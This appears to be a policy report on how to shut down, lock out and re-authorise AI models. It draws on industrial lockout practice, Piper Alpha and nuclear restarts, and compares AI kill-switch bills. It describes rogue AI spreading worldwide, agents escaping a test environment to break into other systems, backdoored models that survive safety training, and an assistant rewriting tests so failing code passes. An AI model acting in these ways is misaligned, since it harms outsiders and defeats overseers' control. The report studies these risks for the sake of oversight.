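If copies of a model were running in many countries and threatening people on a large scale, a government might consider far more drastic action. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

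The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war. The pulse might also harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself, because it would damage the power grids and communications those people depend on.

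Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very difficult. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- The 12 organisations that run the root of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could shut it down. Nine have headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
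- People could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and some 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

All three would slow the AI's spread without removing it from the computers it was already using. The people trying to remove it would also have to coordinate without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies lost services they rely on.

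The third measure is to release other software against the rogue AI. One kind would copy itself across the internet and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another would search for the AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other measures, but also highly speculative. Software that people can keep under control may be too restricted to defeat a rogue AI without such limits. However, its operators could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines.

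Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but suggests they would probably be better wherever authorities can identify particular targets. Governments and companies could use many more local measures if they planned together before a crisis, because a country acting alone at short notice cannot organise shutdowns at other people's sites. Vermeer also concludes that, without reliable tools for stopping an AI that has spread around the world, preventing the spread matters most.

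## Authorising the return to service

Most lockouts end with a restart. After repairing the press, the fitter has to return it to service without hurting anyone. A developer whose 24,000 chips have been off for weeks has to do the same with less evidence, since nobody can tell by looking at a model whether a repair has worked.

### Taking the locks off

Under OSHA's rule, an authorised employee first inspects the machine for forgotten tools and missing parts, then checks that everyone is clear. Each worker removes their own lock, and the operators are told that the locks are off before anyone restores the power. The thoroughness of the inspection depends on the machine. On a simple one, according to OSHA's enforcement manual, a foreman may just ask whether the crew has finished and spot-check the guards. A complicated one may require the manufacturer's specifications and a start-up checklist,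 and at a very large one the employer may need horns or bells to clear people away.

Investigators can leave things behind in software too. To study the failure, they may have copied the weights, opened test accounts or switched off a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If they made two copies of the weights, the developer in the example has eleven to account for, but the inventory from before the shutdown lists only nine.

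OSHA lets an employer remove the lock of a worker who has left the site, but not for convenience or because the worker is at the other end of the plant. OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, a training page, adds that the employer must already have specific procedures and training for such a removal. For AI compute, the equivalent of an absent worker is a key holder whom nobody can reach, not a regulator that has read the application and refused to sign. If a key holder can't be reached, a named deputy should decide.

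Some repairs must be tested under power before they are finished. OSHA lets a crew remove the locks for such a test, but only for as long as the test needs power, and some other protection must be in place while the machine runs. The lockout rule continues to apply until the machine can do its normal job.

Investigators will need a provision for temporary test runs, because they can hardly find out why a model misbehaved without running it. They could power up two servers, enough for one replica, in a room with no outside connection, give the model imitation targets, and then lock the servers again. Permission to test and permission to return to service should be separate documents, so that nobody can mistake one for the other.

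### Handing the plant back

Many sites add a permit-to-work system when work is dangerous or involves several crews. *Permits to work* (2025), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a permit as a document that authorises certain people to do specific work within a set time. The people who authorise the work and those who do it sign declarations, as do the shifts that hand it over, where necessary. Before the equipment goes back into service, whoever issued the permit declares it ready for normal use. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists failure to hand over plant in a safe condition as a possible cause of a major accident.

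Jobs often stop halfway because a part is missing or the shift ends. Under HSG250 guidance, a suspended permit stays live until someone cancels it, and it should record the condition in which the crew left the plant. It also has to be where the person about to start the equipment will see it, and refer to any other permit for the same equipment. Shift changes are a weak point, since many permits may need attention at once. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* suggests spreading them out or adding authorisers at busy times.

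OSHA's manual describes how a small misunderstanding led to a death at a concrete pipe factory in Tennessee. A mixer operator switched off the power at the breaker panel, put no lock or tag on it, and went to make a telephone call. A 25-year-old labourer who cleaned the mixer every day didn't know this. The labourer flipped the same breaker back on, apparently believing that this turned the power off, and climbed into the mixer. The operator then returned and pressed the mixer's switch to check that the mixer had no power. It started, and the labourer died of the injuries.

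### Piper Alpha

The same kind of confusion probably destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, on the night of 6 July 1988. Explosions and fire killed 165 of the 226 people aboard and two members of a rescue crew. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen sat for 180 days, but it could establish only the most likely cause because most of the wreckage was on the sea bed and none of the platform's senior managers had survived.

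The platform had two pumps for condensate, a liquid made mainly of propane. Pump B was running, and staff had isolated pump A for maintenance that had not yet begun. Under a separate permit, a fitter had removed pump A's pressure relief valve for recertification and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. When the valve was ready to be refitted, no lifting equipment was available (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2018), so the fitter suspended the permit until the next day.

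After that, nearly every way of passing on the news failed. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the inquiry's report, describes how a supervisor returned the suspended permit without telling the operators the status of the job. At the shift handover people discussed the pump but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. The two permits did not refer to each other. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* explains that staff kept suspended permits in the safety office and filed them by trade, so an operator looking for everything on pump A could have missed one. The valve's position was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, where nobody standing beside the pump could see it.

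At about 9.45 p.m. pump B stopped and would not restart. The operators needed a pump to keep up production, and as far as they knew nobody had started work on pump A. Macleod and Richardson think it was not unreasonable for the operators to consider using pump A. Nobody had locked its valves, so they only had to restore its electrical power and reconnect its air supply. Around 30 kilograms of condensate probably escaped past the loose plate in 30 seconds, and the condensate exploded at about 10 p.m.

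The permit for the valve served as a tag, but it was in the wrong room. If the fitter had also padlocked the pump's isolation valves and kept the key, the night shift would have had to find the fitter before restarting the pump, and they would probably have learned about the missing valve.

A rigger's death in an accident on Piper Alpha in September 1987 had already exposed faults in both the permits and the handovers. The operator, Occidental, pleaded guilty in the resulting case, but the Center for Chemical Process Safety found no substantive improvement afterwards. The person who monitored the permit system reported no problems, and managers took this to mean that there were none. Thirty years later, the Loss Prevention Bulletin still described incomplete handback signatures as a common shortcoming.

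A developer could repeat this accident with its own work tickets. One team might retrain the model while another switches off a safety filter to reproduce the failure and goes home with the filter still off. An engineer who sees only the finished retraining ticket may then start the model. To prevent this, the developer should file every ticket under the model's workload number, whichever team opened it, and block the restart while any of them is open.

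### A reactor that stayed off for two years

On Piper Alpha, the people who needed the pump decided to start it. The owner of an American nuclear plant that has shut down over serious problems needs approval from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to restart it. The NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) sets out the current procedure.

1. The head of the NRC's regional office sets up an oversight panel. It usually includes managers from the region and from headquarters, along with the senior inspector stationed at the plant.
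2. An order or a letter to the owner states what it must do before it may restart.
3. The panel reviews the previous year's inspection findings and performance data that bear on the shutdown, and writes a restart checklist. A companion document justifies each item. The checklist has to cover the extent of the problem, meaning whether the same fault exists elsewhere in the plant.
4. The owner makes its corrections, and the NRC verifies that they deal with the items on the list.
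5. The regional head decides, with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters, and authorises the restart in a letter. If the shutdown was under an order from the Commission itself, the Commission may have to approve as well.
6. Closer oversight continues after the restart until the regional head separately ends it.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio went through an earlier version of this process. It shut down in February 2002 to refuel, and workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC set up a panel to monitor the repairs and judge the plant's readiness (NRC, *0350 Oversight Panel for 2001*). According to Nuclear Engineering International, the owner, FirstEnergy, had to show that the safety systems would work and that it had dealt with the plant's "safety culture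 and management problems". FirstEnergy hoped to restart the plant in April 2003, but the panel was still deliberating when it briefed senior managers on 23 February 2004. The briefing book includes the status of the checklist, a list of public meetings and replies to public inquiries (NRC, 2004). The NRC approved the restart that March, just over two years after the shutdown.

FirstEnergy could replace a damaged lid, and an inspector could examine the new one. It took judgement to decide whether managers who had missed years of corrosion would catch the next fault, and a regulator deciding whether to return an AI model to service would face mostly questions of that kind. The NRC could also draw on decades of engineering standards.

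A reactor needs inspection before a restart even when nothing went wrong. Three Mile Island Unit 1 closed in 2019 because it was losing money (the 1979 accident was at Unit 2). Under the NRC's *Crane Clean Energy Center/Three Mile Island Unit 1 Restart Inspection Plan*, inspectors sample key aspects of the owner's readiness to give the restart decision an "objective and documented basis". An AI service that has been off for a year would need a similar inspection, because staff will have left and the surrounding software will have changed.

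### A return-to-service permit for the model

Suppose the three providers isolated the model because agents running on it had broken into other companies' computers. The developer has investigated, retrained the model and applied to restart it. The table is a draft of the permit.

| Item | Entry in the example | Can present methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for isolation | Agents entered other companies' systems; dates, and who ordered the shutdown | Yes, if logs survive |
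| Cause found | A wrong network setting let the agents out; training had rewarded finishing a task by any route | Partly. Engineers can trace a setting, but can rarely prove why a model acted as it did |
| Changes made | Corrected network rules, fewer permissions for agents, retrained weights | Yes for the rules and permissions; weakly for the effect of retraining |
| Tests passed | Each test, the number of trials, all failures, and who ran it | Partly. Tests can find a fault but cannot rule one out |
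| Exact version | Cryptographic hashes of the weights and of everything that runs with them | Yes for stored files; less surely for what the chips are running |
| Sites cleared | Three racks at provider A; everything else stays locked | Yes, by inspection |
| Staged restart | 15 replicas, then 150, 750 and 1,500, with at least a week at each of the first three stages | Yes |
| Monitoring | What staff watch, and which results require them to stop | Partly. Monitoring misses some attacks |
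| Expiry | Each stage ends on a set date unless the signatories renew it | Yes, through the control plane or by people on site; chips that enforce an expiry are still a proposal |
| Signatories | Developer, provider A, auditor and regulator, each stating what they checked | Yes for the signatures; the checking depends on staff and access |

#### Evidence that the repair worked

A mechanic can refit a valve and pressure-test the joint, but retraining an AI model makes small changes to billions of numbers, and the developer has to infer from the model's behaviour whether the fault has gone. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted the fault themselves, so their result doesn't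 show how often such faults arise by accident, but it shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still have such a fault.

Even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, the numbers are discouraging. If it fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, of

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

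Running 10,000 tests without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. If the full service handles 10 million requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30 million tests without a failure, all resembling real use.

The permit should therefore rest as far as possible on changes outside the model. An auditor can test a blocked network connection much as a mechanic tests a valve, and the block protects outsiders however the retraining changed the model. If the developer's only argument is that the model now behaves better, the signatories have good reason to refuse the permit or allow only a very restricted service.

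#### The version and the locks

Matching hashes show that the stored weights are the ones the testers examined, but a model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, filters, the tools it can use and the software that serves it. The permit needs hashes of all of these, since a change to any could make the tests irrelevant. Someone independent should also watch the provider load the files, because a matching hash in storage does not prove that the chips are running the same weights.

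The permit must not release the old version of the model. Engineers commonly respond to a faulty update by restoring the previous version, and Kubernetes by default keeps ten earlier versions of a service's settings for this purpose. If the retrained model crashed, a routine rollback could bring back the model that broke into other companies. Before the restart, the developer should delete the old settings and confirm that every copy of the old weights, including the investigators' two, is still locked.

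The three racks in the first stage at provider A have six breakers, but the keys to the padlocks on all 300 breakers are in one box. Opening it for that stage would expose the other 294 keys. It is easier to sort the keys into a separate box for each stage at shutdown, and have the regulator, the auditor and the provider each lock every box.

#### Restarting in stages

A staged restart provides further evidence from real use while limiting the damage from any failure. The table applies the 3 ÷ *n* formula to a week at each stage, assuming that requests rise in proportion to the number of replicas and no failures occur.

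| Replicas | Racks | Requests in a week | Failures a day still possible at full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 700,000 | 43 |
| 150 | 30 | 7 million | 4.3 |
| 750 | 150 | 35 million | 0.9 |

These limits hold only if staff notice every failure. If monitoring caught a random half of the failures, the limits would double. Blind spots like those in Anthropic's test of its own monitoring are worse, because staff would miss the failures there however much traffic they monitored. An attacker might also wait until the full service is back.

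A small restart does not reduce the risk of theft in proportion to its size, because each of the 15 replicas contains the complete weights. The controls on copying data out therefore have to be at full strength from the first day.

Once the restart reaches the other two providers, each needs a standing instruction to stop again if it loses contact with whoever is coordinating. On Piper Alpha, the first explosion cut communications. Managers on neighbouring platforms assumed someone would tell them if they needed to shut down, so their oil kept feeding the fire for up to an hour.

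#### What a signature is worth

Each signatory should state what it examined, because a regulator that has only read the developer's report can vouch for much less than one that ran its own tests. Government inspections had not prevented Piper Alpha. In the Commons debate on the inquiry's report, the opposition's Frank Dobson said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 North Sea installations (Hansard, 1990). The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. The Loss Prevention Bulletin gives the department's conflict of interest as a reason, since it was also responsible for developing oil and gas. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production before safety. An AI regulator could face the same suspicion if its ministry also promotes the industry, and it would be simpler to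 give the key to a body that does not have both roles.

### Pressure to restart and pressure to stay off

The idle chips in the example cost about $1.15 million a day in rent, not counting lost sales. Suppose another week of testing would cut the chance of a second incident by two percentage points, and such an incident would cost outsiders $1 billion. The week would save outsiders $20 million on average and cost about $8 million in chip rent, so waiting is worthwhile overall, but the developer would have to pay for it.

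Regulators can feel this pressure too. In 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse and similar plants inspected by the end of the year, but it agreed to let FirstEnergy run the Davis-Besse reactor until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed largely because it wanted to limit the company's costs. The NRC's chairman rejected that finding.

Users also press for a return to service, sometimes for legitimate reasons. A hospital that relied on the model to decide which scans doctors read first may be treating urgent patients late.

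Officials also have reasons never to approve a restart. They will be blamed if they sign a permit and a second incident follows, but they seldom have to answer for the patient whose scan was delayed because they refused. A cautious official can always ask for one more test, since no number of tests will prove the model safe. The NRC's checklist is a partial remedy. If the signatories list and justify the conditions for restart soon after the shutdown, they can still add one when new evidence appears, but they have to explain why.

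A deadline helps when signatories simply delay. They might have ten working days to approve, refuse with reasons or name the missing evidence. If they miss the deadline, the model should stay off and the decision should pass to a named superior. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, an understaffed regulator could release a dangerous model by failing to respond.

The developer should be able to appeal a refusal to people who took no part in it, and the locks should stay on until those people decide. They should consider only the evidence that the signatories saw and send anything new back to the signatories, so that the developer can't use the appeal to seek more lenient reviewers. The auditor and victims of the first incident need a similar chance to object to an approval. Two days' notice before anyone removes a lock would give them one.

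A partial restart is often the best option for users who can't wait. The hospital could have a version that reads scans and has no internet access, tools or other customers. An older model that was never involved may work just as well, in which case the signatories don't have to unlock anything. A concession for one hospital could gradually become a general service that nobody approved, so the permit should name the users and expire like any other stage.

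Some models will never meet the conditions. The signatories should set a deadline, perhaps six months after the shutdown, for deciding whether to continue the investigation or retire the model. If they retire it, they can destroy their parts of the key to the encrypted weights, and the providers can use their racks again.

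## How current laws and proposals compare with lockout/tagout

A return-to-service permit binds nobody unless a contract or a law requires it. Lawmakers have so far written mostly about how to stop an AI system, and very little about keeping it off or restarting it. Six questions drawn from the lockout procedure help to compare their measures:

- Must anyone list what runs the system and what could restart it?
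- Must anyone cut the supply at a true isolation point, instead of just sending a command?
- Must a lock hold that cut in place?
- Must someone independent of the operator check that the system is off?
- Must the operator test the shutdown regularly, before any emergency?
- Must anyone meet stated conditions before a restart?

The table includes OSHA's lockout rule as a benchmark. The entries for California follow the state's summary of its recommendations and press reports.

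| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Inventory | Isolation point | Lock | Independent verification | Regular testing | Restart conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's lockout rule | In force | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a tag in limited cases | No | Yes | Steps, but no conditions |
| H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | No | No | No | Yes, after each order | No | No |
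| California's November recommendations | Not yet a bill | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Partly: developers must demonstrate a shutdown | Not mentioned |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | No | No | Yes, a yearly audit | Partly, through the audit | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force, with duties phased in | No | No, a stop button is enough | No | For some systems | Before sale | Partly: a new assessment after major changes |

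H.R. 9917 does best on verification, which is the weakest part of OSHA's lockout/tagout rule because OSHA leaves it to employers and their workers. The bill does worse on the other five questions.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 30 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

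#### Which companies it covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. It would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 87 days on all 24,000 chips in the example.

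The company must also offer the system to others, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Renting the 24,000 chips costs about $420 million a year, so the developer would qualify if its revenue exceeded that rent by about a fifth. A start-up that released its first model in March could pass $500 million by the summer and still be outside the Act until January. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could use an update to remove that delay.

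The three providers in the example only rent out chips, so the Act would not cover them. It might cover a cloud company that sells access to the model through its own service, but as an operator of the model, not as the owner of the breakers. A developer that receives an order can therefore send commands, but the staff who can open 300 breakers at provider A do not work for it. The developer could comply fully only if its rental contract gave it the right to have the racks turned off.

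#### What a company would have to be able to do

The Secretary would require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from answering requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Act does not define "shut down". A developer that set the number of replicas to zero could argue that it had complied, even if an orchestrator could restart them. The list also does not mention training, so it is unclear whether an order could halt a training run for the model's successor.

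When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated scale of responses, such as slowing the system, limiting its computing power or disabling one capability. Another possible response is to move the services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which could keep a hospital working if the earlier version does not have the same fault. The Secretary must also publish shutdown standards within 180 days. These could cover inventories, isolation points and locks, but they would be voluntary.

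#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Act lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
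- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the Act calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four requires actual harm, so officials would not always have to wait for a disaster. But they would depend heavily on the company to report an incident, and it would have 15 days to do so after becoming aware of it. Someone could copy the weights to a new provider and start them there in under half an hour.

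The incident that prompted the bill might not qualify. All four kinds exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could answer that the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the Act doesn't define "other structured testing", and it probably wouldn't cover a model that a company has never offered to anyone else.

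#### Orders and verification

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then, as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and telemetry (the system's operating records), notify operators and users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order.

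Preserving the weights makes sense because investigators will need them. In lockout terms, though, the weights are stored energy that the Act leaves unsecured, because it does not limit who may hold the nine copies or require anyone to encrypt them.

After the company confirms, the Secretary must verify compliance "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". The word "or" allows the Secretary to rely on telemetry alone, which may come from the same control plane that carried the stop command. On-site inspection would provide better evidence, but the cloud providers own the racks, and the Act gives inspectors no express right to enter their buildings. The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony from the providers and open an investigation. The Act also requires only one check, although a 30-day shutdown needs ongoing monitoring.

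#### What happens after the stop

The introduced text has no conditions for restarting a system. Suppose the developer stops all 1,500 replicas, confirms that they have stopped, passes the inspection and restarts the model a week later. Unless the order specified how long the model had to stay off, lawyers could dispute whether the developer had violated it. An order without an end date could also keep a repaired model off indefinitely, because the Act does not require the Secretary to review the order.

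The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the petition counts as refused. That is the right default for safety, because the model stays off when the Secretary is slow. But the Secretary also issued the order, so the first independent review is in the federal appeals court in Washington, where the company must file within 60 days of the order.

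#### Penalties

After notice and a chance for a hearing, a company that breaks the Act could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A developer that only just meets the revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day from the model, less than either maximum fine. A company with $10 billion a year in revenue from a model takes in about $27 million a day, more than either maximum, so the Attorney General's power to seek a court order would matter more than the fine.

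The Act also exempts minor violations and those caused by a technical defect if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. If the developer overlooked provider C and left 250 replicas running, it could call the oversight a technical defect. The exemption is reasonable for a late report, but an amendment should exclude violations of emergency orders.

The Secretary could fix some of the Act's other weaknesses through rules, for instance by defining a shutdown to include closing every listed restart path. Congress would almost certainly need to add wording to impose duties on cloud providers that only rent out chips, and to set binding conditions for a restart.

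### California, from SB 1047 to the November recommendations

An earlier California bill went further than H.R. 9917 on the role of cloud providers. An April 2024 version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The version that reached the governor defined a full shutdown as halting the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and derivative that the developer controlled. This definition left out copies controlled by others, which no developer could have recalled.

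SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a covered model. This duty would have fallen on the companies with access to the breakers, although software controls would probably have satisfied it. According to a later text from the California Legislature, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 to check its compliance, and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report.

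Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". OSHA's rule uses almost the same phrase about tags.

California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to disclose information about their ability to shut down a model but, unlike the earlier bill, did not require them to have that ability.

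The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, gave a state agency two months to report on whether several changes to the law were feasible and likely to work. One was a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation checking "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. Those checks are closer to OSHA's periodic inspections than anything in H.R. 9917. The order did not require any developer to build a switch.

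The agency released its recommendations on 18 November after consulting four outside experts. According to the state's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

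A demonstration is better evidence than a written protocol, much as trying a machine's start button is better evidence than reading its manual. But a developer could demonstrate that it can stop a model without showing that the model would stay off. The demonstration would be more useful if it ended with an auditor trying to start a harmless program through each path that could be used to restart the model.

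The agency also recommends licensing auditors and considering whether state officials, rather than the companies, should assign their work. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The recommended changes would reduce this pressure, which is the main weakness of having an auditor hold the key.

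None of this is law, but legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Even if a bill passes quickly, inspections might have to wait, because Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organisations. California would also find it easier to enforce an order against a developer with offices in the state than against a provider whose racks are in Virginia.

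### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a rival bill in Congress, could limit what California does. As introduced, it would prevent states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers in three areas: disclosing risks, reporting incidents and undergoing outside audits. These areas include the audits that would lend credibility to a duty to be able to shut a model down, though they do not obviously include the duty itself. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

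The same day, three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, it includes civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The outline leaves states free to adopt stronger protections.

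Senate negotiators have been working on a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would override state AI laws. One clear advantage of blocking a model before its release, rather than stopping it later, is that no hospital depends on it yet.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under H.R. 9917, the order comes before the court case.

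The federal government has already stopped two models without any of these bills, through its June 2026 export-control order to Anthropic. Alan Rozenshtein argues in Lawfare that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

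The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include some of those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The "safe state" requirement is valuable because designers must consider what happens to a patient or a power line when the software stops. However, OSHA's definition of an isolating device excludes controls such as stop buttons.

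A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind in the example. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider under the Act is the company that develops the model or has it developed, so here too the duty falls on that company and not on the one that owns the chips. A recall would have little practical effect on a model whose weights anyone can download.

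Of these measures, the Act comes closest to a return-to-service rule. It requires a new assessment of whether a high-risk system complies after a company substantially modifies it. Retraining a system after an accident could trigger that requirement, but for many high-risk systems the company may carry out the assessment itself.

### Who should be able to order a shutdown

Supporters of a shutdown power start from the events of last summer. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, recounts that OpenAI's models moved around the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. It argues that a person who did this would have committed a felony. The events show that a company can lose control of its agents, but they are weaker evidence for a government shutdown power.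 The main failure in those four days was that nobody noticed, so an official with the authority to stop the agents would not have known to use it.

The campaign group ControlAI makes a better argument for public authority in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*. It points out that a developer that discovers a serious problem in another company's system may need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A government may also need to stop several companies at once, but has no infrastructure for doing so. A single shutdown power would help with both problems if officials also kept a tested list of contacts. H.R. 9917 would grant the power but does not require the list or any joint exercise with the companies and their cloud providers.

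In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. H.R. 9917 makes clear that the Secretary decides, but it only partly settles what would be shut off, because it doesn't define "shut down."

The critics are largely right on the third question. Suppose someone asks a coding assistant to repair a program, and the assistant instead rewrites the test so that the broken program passes. The assistant has pursued a goal that its developer did not intend, which fits the opening words of the Act's loss-of-control definition. The Secretary would have trouble defending a full shutdown over this in court, because an order must be proportionate, but the company would already have shut the model down by then.

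The problem extends beyond this bill. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach in AI companies' published safety frameworks. Bureau of AI recommends that companies write down observable signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and name the person who must respond to each. Legislators could similarly tie the strongest orders to a short list of events that an outsider can check, and use milder measures for other events.

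The second worry is political abuse. The commentator Jeff Charles objects in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) that H.R. 9917 would let the government shut down AI on a whim. That is overstated, because the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sues. But the two officials need not agree, so in lockout terms the Secretary holds the only key, and the report to Congress has no deadline. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could keep its product off for weeks. Requiring a second official to approve any order that lasts more than a few days would make abuse harder without delaying the initial shutdown.

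Rozenshtein's point about the June order complicates this objection, because officials have already closed two models under a law that Congress wrote for exports. People who fear political abuse therefore have a reason to want a shutdown statute, provided that it limits officials more tightly than the powers they use now.

The two sides also disagree about what should happen before a decision is made. Under lockout, the machine stays off until everyone with a lock agrees to remove it. Legal protections against the state usually let a person or business carry on until the government proves its case. H.R. 9917 follows the first approach and Anthropic's bill follows the second. When agents are already attacking other companies, waiting for a judge before the first stop seems too risky, because a copy of the model can reach another provider in under half an hour. The argument for going to court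 first is much stronger for a model that has not been released or has already stopped. A statute could let officials order an immediate stop and require a judge to rule within three days. If the order proved mistaken, a developer earning $500 million a year would lose about $4 million in revenue over those three days.

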